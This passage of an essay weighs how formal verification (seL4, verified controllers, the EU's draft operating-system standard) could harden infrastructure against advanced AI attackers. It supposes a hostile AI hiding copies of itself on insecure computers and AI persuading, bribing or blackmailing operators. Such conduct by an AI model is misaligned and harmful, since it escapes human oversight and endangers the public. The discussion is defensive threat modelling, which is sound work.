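Atlas Computing believes that AI could make formal verification widespread in "years not decades". Adoption so far has been much slower. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre began examining seL4 in 2016 and, ten years later, described a handful of projects to build products with it.

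Verified replacements do not always attract users. miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, took ten years to develop and is little used. Its interface differs from that of the popular OpenSSL, so programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use it. When Mozilla adopted a verified cryptography library for Firefox, one obstacle was that the automatically generated code did not match its programmers' style. AI can remove both obstacles by adapting interfaces and rewriting code, while the proof checker guards against mistakes.

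AI can do less about equipment. Suppose industrial controllers last 20 years, owners replace an equal share of them each year, and every new one is secure from 2028 onwards. Only a quarter of the controllers in use would be secure by 2033, and replacement would not finish until 2048.

Owners could speed this up by starting with the machines that could do the most damage, or by putting a small verified device in front of each old controller to filter its commands. They could also keep the hardware and move its old software into a virtual machine, as DornerWorks plans to do with satellites. But some organisations that run critical infrastructure hesitate to install even urgent patches, because they cannot tolerate an interruption.

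The comparison with earthquake codes is too optimistic in one respect, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can seek out the machines that have not been secured. Replacing them gradually therefore protects society less than the share of secure machines suggests.

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann expect people to keep buying affordable patches until disaster strikes, and then to spend more on familiar methods because those count as best practice. They still want a secure system to exist by then, even a small one, so that the survivors have something to move to. This goal is more modest and much more plausible than replacing everything first.

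### A far more capable attacker

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that intelligence gives no advantage against a valid proof, because even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. They also argue that anything without a proof will fail. For this they rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, and on the fact that a computer has a finite number of states. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

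An attack can exist but be infeasible to find. One of the $2^{128}$ possible keys will open a file encrypted with a 128-bit key, but trying them all at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years. A cleverer attacker gains little unless the cipher has a weakness. Most modern cryptography relies on unproved but well-tested assumptions that no such weakness exists, so a system without a proof of security will not necessarily fail.

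The theorem also applies to a mathematical description of the computer. A more capable attacker can't refute the proof but can look for ways the real machine, or the people around it, differ from that description. For example, such an attacker might target a hypothetical water plant whose verified controller runs on seL4, reads a chlorine sensor, takes commands from an office computer, and switches a dosing pump on and off.

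#### The specification and the world

Suppose the engineers prove that the controller switches the chlorine pump off whenever the sensor's reading is at or above the safe limit. If the sensor reads too low, the theorem does not protect the people who drink the water, because the true concentration can exceed the limit while the reading stays below it.

The engineers can put the sensor's accuracy into the proof. If its error is never more than $\varepsilon$, they can make the controller switch the pump off at $L - \varepsilon$. Then

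$$c \ge L \;\Longrightarrow\; m \ge L - \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the pump is off}.$$

An attacker might tamper with the sensor and break this assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors. With three, the middle reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value as long as at least two are accurate, so the attacker has to corrupt two. They want researchers to work out similar error bounds for locks, motors and other physical devices.

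This works where engineers know what to measure, but the controller will not react to a poison it has no sensor for. In the seL4 Foundation's summit programme, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argues more broadly that every component can behave as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

The gap is far wider in Tegmark and Omohundro's example, in which a program for designing molecules must prove that each design is safe for humans. Nobody has a model of the human body that would support such a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro do recommend starting with goals that are easy to state, such as preventing anyone without valid credentials from accessing a computer. They also accept that the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify, so they would use AI to extract what the models have learned and turn it into ordinary code. That technique is much less mature than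 proving a kernel correct.

#### The systems nobody has hardened

The plant's office computer still runs ordinary software. An attacker who takes it over can send the controller a valid command to add more chlorine. The verified kernel is designed to deliver that command, because the office computer has the right to send commands.

The engineers can reduce that right. If the controller accepts only doses within a safe range, the attacker can waste chlorine or make the water taste bad but cannot poison anyone. This again applies the principle of least authority, and it lets a small verified component limit the damage from a large unverified one.

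*Gaming the Future* argues that the benefits multiply when engineers apply the principle at several levels, from whole networks down to individual functions. In its example, which uses purely illustrative numbers, each level removes one ninth of the remaining risk, so $(8/9)^5$, or about 55%, is left after five levels. The book also acknowledges that the process stops at any box containing old software, because nobody can control how the parts inside interact.

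The effect of hardening only part of a country's infrastructure depends on the attacker's aim. If 90 of 100 water plants are secure, an attacker can still harm a city served by one of the other ten, but cannot cut off most of the country's water through the plants' controllers. Hardening is least effective against an AI trying to hide copies of itself, which can use any insecure computer with enough memory and processing power. Hardening a few vital systems makes a catastrophe less likely, but it does not keep a hostile AI off the internet.

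#### Attacks on the equipment

An attacker could also hire someone to open a valve at the plant by hand, or tamper with the controller before delivery. Tegmark and Omohundro want secure hardware to use sensors to detect tampering and then erase its secret keys. They acknowledge that an attacker who wants only to stop the plant can trigger the erasure on purpose.

They also name Intel's protected memory regions as an existing step towards such hardware, though the 2025 attacks with cheap devices on the memory wires show that these regions still fall well short. If proofs rule out any way in through software, an AI would need people or robots at each site, which would make a simultaneous attack on thousands of plants much harder to organise.

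#### People

An attacker might not need to break anything, because a phone call in the plant manager's voice could persuade an operator to switch the controller to manual. Miller and his co-authors admit that attackers can trick people into misusing rights they legitimately hold.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to persuade, bribe and blackmail people, so they conclude that no small group should be able to cause a catastrophe. They propose that secure hardware enforce fixed conditions for each dangerous action. Because people must still be able to change those conditions as circumstances change, they also propose rules for doing so, such as requiring a vote.

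Requiring several keyholders to approve a change helps if they make mistakes independently. If an attacker has a 20% chance of deceiving each of five keyholders independently, and a change requires three of them, the attacker succeeds about 6% of the time. But one convincing forgery could deceive all five. Delays and checks through a separate channel would make this harder, but they would also slow the response to a real emergency.

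### Perfect boundaries or expensive attacks

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann aim for software with no way in at all. Kry10, a company whose operating system is based on seL4, aims instead for defenders to make an attack so costly that adversaries turn to other targets. In the seL4 Foundation's summit programme, its chief scientist, Martin Dehnel-Wild, describes security as an economic problem in these terms. He thinks that achieving this at scale depends far more on wider use than on stronger proofs. He blames his own field for many of the remaining obstacles, including exaggerated promises and tools that are painful to use.

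The economic approach is sensible for a company choosing its next product, because a proof that takes ten more years protects nobody in the meantime and most attackers have limited budgets. It has two weaknesses as a defence against advanced AI. The first is that AI reduces the attacker's costs, so a system that was expensive enough to break last year may not be this year. An exploit that takes $1 million to develop and works on 10,000 machines costs $100 per machine. If AI can develop it for $10,000, it costs $1 per machine.

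The other weakness is that attackers deterred from one target move to another. This helps Kry10's customer, but it doesn't make society as a whole safer unless the other targets improve too. An attacker who wants to disable a particular power grid also won't switch to a different target.

The two approaches call for much of the same practical work. A proved boundary forces an attacker to use an unproved component, a physical device or a deceived employee. An attacker has to pay again at every site to use some of these routes, which is the economic result Dehnel-Wild wants. Deception may be an exception, because AI could make it nearly as cheap to copy as software.

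### The EU's draft standard for operating systems

Regulation could create demand for verified software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for products that contain software. If a product follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The EU has asked for 41 such standards, including one for operating systems from the standards body ETSI.

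Early drafts did not mention formal verification. June Andronick, head of the seL4 Foundation, points out in its summit programme that the omission would have penalised verified systems. Their makers would also have had to produce weaker evidence, for instance by running a tool that searches source code for memory errors. She proposed proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as new ways of reducing risk, and the drafting group accepted all three.

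In the April 2026 draft, ETSI's *Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), the item on functional correctness covers all security-relevant parts of the product. The manufacturer must:

- prove that the source code conforms to a formal specification, with a sound verification tool
- document why the tool and the specification are adequate
- explain how to run the tool and produce the proof
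- list the assumptions behind the proof in enough detail for someone to check them on the real product

The last point addresses a weakness found throughout the field. A theorem about seL4 depends, for example, on the assumption that devices cannot overwrite the kernel, and a buyer needs to know whether a particular machine meets that assumption. The draft also covers timing leaks separately, with one item on preventing known leaks and another on telling users about the remaining risk.

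The measures that the draft requires of a product depend on its security profile, and the profiles range from wireless speakers to company servers that host many untrusted users. The draft thus gives formal verification official recognition without making it a general requirement.

The text could still change. The public consultation on ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), a later draft, closed on 25 October 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), an independent guide, ETSI's drafts were awaiting a formal vote on 11 November. None had yet become a harmonised standard. The guide also notes that the set has no draft for processors or microcontrollers with security functions, so makers of CHERI chips do not yet have an equivalent from ETSI.

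### The certification deadlock and reasons to wait

Outside such standards, regulators have been reluctant to require proofs. A panel description in the seL4 Foundation's summit programme explains the deadlock:

- Companies will not invest in mature tools and training until there is a market.
- The market will not grow until authorities require the technology.
- Authorities will not require it until it is mature.

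The regulators' caution about requiring proofs now is reasonable, because few companies could supply them and few officials could judge them. Voluntary steps can ease the deadlock. Kry10 has written a manual for building systems that could pass safety certification. In one of its examples, a machine has a separate safety function that stops it when a person comes too close. The manual shows how to protect that function from faults elsewhere in the system, partly through seL4's isolation. Government buyers such as the National Cyber Security Centre can also pay for early products before a wider market exists.

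Public money is especially useful for shared software. If someone verified OpenSSL, every user would benefit, but its maintainers would carry most of the burden. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem but do not remove it, because someone still has to write the specification and maintain the result. ARIA's decision to make its tools open source addresses part of the problem, though the programme has not yet decided who will maintain them once its funding ends.

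Individual companies have their own reasons to delay securing their software. *Gaming the Future* observes that a small company can escape attack despite using insecure software because attackers have bigger targets, and that it gains more from releasing a product quickly than from securing it. By the time the company is large enough to attract attackers, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. AI weakens this strategy because attackers can automate attacks on small targets too.

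The proposal treats blockchains as a hopeful exception. Anyone who breaks into one can take the money at once, and the victims usually cannot recover it, so insecure systems fail early and publicly. Ransomware has a similar but milder effect, because it harms vulnerable organisations one at a time while the rest of the world still works. But it improves security only if the victims replace what failed, which requires a secure alternative on the market. Owners of infrastructure face weaker pressure than owners of cryptocurrency, because much of the harm from a failed water or power supply falls on people who had no say in choosing the software.
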